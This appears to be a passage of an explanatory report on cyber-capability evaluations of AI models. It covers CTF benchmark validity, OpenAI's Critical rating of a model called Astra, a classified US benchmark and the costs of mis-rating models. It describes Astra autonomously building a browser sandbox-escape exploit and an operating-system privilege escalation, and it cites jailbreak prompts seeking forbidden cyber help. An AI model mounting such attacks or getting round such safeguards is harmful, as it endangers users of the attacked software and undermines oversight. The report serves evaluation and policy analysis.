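Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered GPT-5 in elite CTF contests. It finished 25th in one of that year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world. The researchers concluded that frontier AI is about as good at hacking as it is at olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, where other models had recently won gold.

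The result is strong evidence of skill at CTFs and would be hard to explain without considerable technical ability. Yet GPT-5 triggered less than a quarter of the known flaws in CyberGym. The two tests used different harnesses and budgets, which may explain some of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar gap, with an almost perfect score on Cybench and a very low one on ExploitGym.

A high CTF score is a good reason to spend money testing whether a model can attack hardened production software, but it doesn't establish that the model can. The most direct test is to give the model real software in a closed environment and see what it does.

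### Ranking models and tracking change

A score can be less precise when it is used to rank models, because only the order has to be right. CTF scores usually give the right order when the models are far apart, as with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They are unreliable for models that are close together, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which were nearly level on AISI's hardest tasks but far apart on browser exploits. A developer can reasonably use CTF scores to choose which model to examine first, since a mistake only wastes some time. Deciding which of two frontier models needs stricter safeguards requires better evidence.

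Scores can track progress between models only if the test stays the same, and developers keep changing their tests. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that it has updated its scoring of ExploitBench since the Sol card, and that the update raised scores slightly. It also replaced the grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, because the public grader misjudged some answers. Both changes may be improvements, but they mean that part of the difference between the old card's scores and the new card's comes from the scoring rather than the model.

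Saturation is a larger problem. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Astra has already reached the ceiling on Irregular's contrived exploitation tasks, so a chart of those scores would show no further progress even if its successors could break into many more real products. Older CTF suites are still useful for tracking models that haven't reached the ceiling, such as small ones that run on a laptop.

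### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, distinguishes "High" from "Critical" cybersecurity ability. CTF scores contributed to decisions about the High level, for which OpenAI used an internal CTF suite and CVE-Bench. It retired both before rating Astra because models had saturated them. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

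- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a complete and novel attack on hardened targets.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI had tested it on public and private benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and on real targets under expert supervision.

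One of the private benchmarks, Sandbox Bench, uses the CTF format without planted flaws. Its 22 challenges use the kinds of software found in OpenAI's own systems, such as programs that read files or filter network traffic, and all but one of the vulnerabilities are zero-days. Astra captured ten flags and Sol captured one. This gap is far wider than on Irregular's contrived exploitation tasks, which suggests that counting captured flags is a good way to score a test if the flaws are real and hard enough.

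The supervised tests are the most direct evidence for the rating. Astra had to compromise a widely used browser and an operating system using flaws that nobody had reported. It had the source code, web access, common research tools and up to 64 subagents. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. When someone opened a web page file, the finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

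These are impressive results, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which counts against OpenAI's rating. The results may differ because Irregular's tests had no internet access, or because the testers meant different things by "hardened". The rating goes a little beyond what any single test established, although Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy range supports it under the second condition.

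OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating, with extra safeguards and limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. That decision assumed the safeguards would work. When OpenAI tested prompts meant to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI's fixed sets of such prompts consist of attacks designed to defeat its earlier models.

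### The classified American benchmark

The US government has begun making similar judgements. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it.

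The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that most of the system is voluntary, but developers can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking.

The deadline was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready on time, but the quoted statement didn't mention the benchmark (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that the administration would show the framework only to participating companies.

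Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those who attended a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but smaller laboratories had to guess which models it covers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that people expected the arrangement to resemble evaluations already under way. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's key role in the testing but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

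The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). No decision to designate a particular model as covered appears to be public.

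Secret tasks improve validity because developers can't train on them and nobody can publish solutions. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks resemble production software, whether the agents had a good harness, or how officials chose the threshold. A benchmark of homework-style code and a benchmark of hardened browsers would produce very different lists of covered models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." The government could meet part of that demand by publishing the types of target, the budgets and the error rates while keeping the tasks secret.

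### What each mistake costs

If a test wrongly makes a model look harmless, the developer may release it without adequate safeguards. The developer can add restrictions to a closed model later, after some damage, but can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. False reassurance therefore does more harm with an open-weight model, so a low score needs stronger evidence that it reflects the model's real ability.

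Wrongly declaring a model dangerous mostly hurts defenders, because restricting a harmless model would delay the repair of real flaws without preventing any attacks. Astra's restrictions show what defenders could lose, even though its rating was probably right. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to interfere more than it ultimately intended. The safeguards can interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the programming interface stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

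A misleading score can also lead people to work on the wrong problems. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By late 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Developers who keep competing on them may spend months on gains that have little bearing on real attacks. Similarly, a company that prepares for the attacks in CTF puzzles could neglect exposed passwords that a much weaker agent could use.

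A safety team can weigh the first two mistakes against each other. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost L, that needlessly restricting a harmless one would cost R, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. Restricting the model is the cheaper choice on average when the probability of danger exceeds

R / (R + L).

If L is nine times R, the threshold is 10%. In the invented example, the model had a 31% chance of being dangerous after a high score, so the team should restrict it even though it is probably harmless. After a low score on the poorly run test, the chance was still 15%, so the team should restrict the model then too. If L were only one and a half times R, the threshold would be 40%, and neither result would justify restrictions.

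CTF scores can justify precautions without proving real-world exploitation ability, because a simple, imperfect test can give a warning months before anyone has finished a better one. OpenAI acted on this reasoning before it rated Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of preliminary results, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company couldn't rule out Critical ability. OpenAI still tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The fuller tests came over the next few weeks.

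A high CTF score is useful evidence of danger only while the test can still distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose a team's initial guess is that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If every dangerous model and 95% of harmless ones score high, a high score raises that probability to just 21%. A team that restricted every high-scoring model would be relying almost entirely on its initial guess. OpenAI based its August warning on newer evaluations and expert judgement, after models had saturated its CTF suite.
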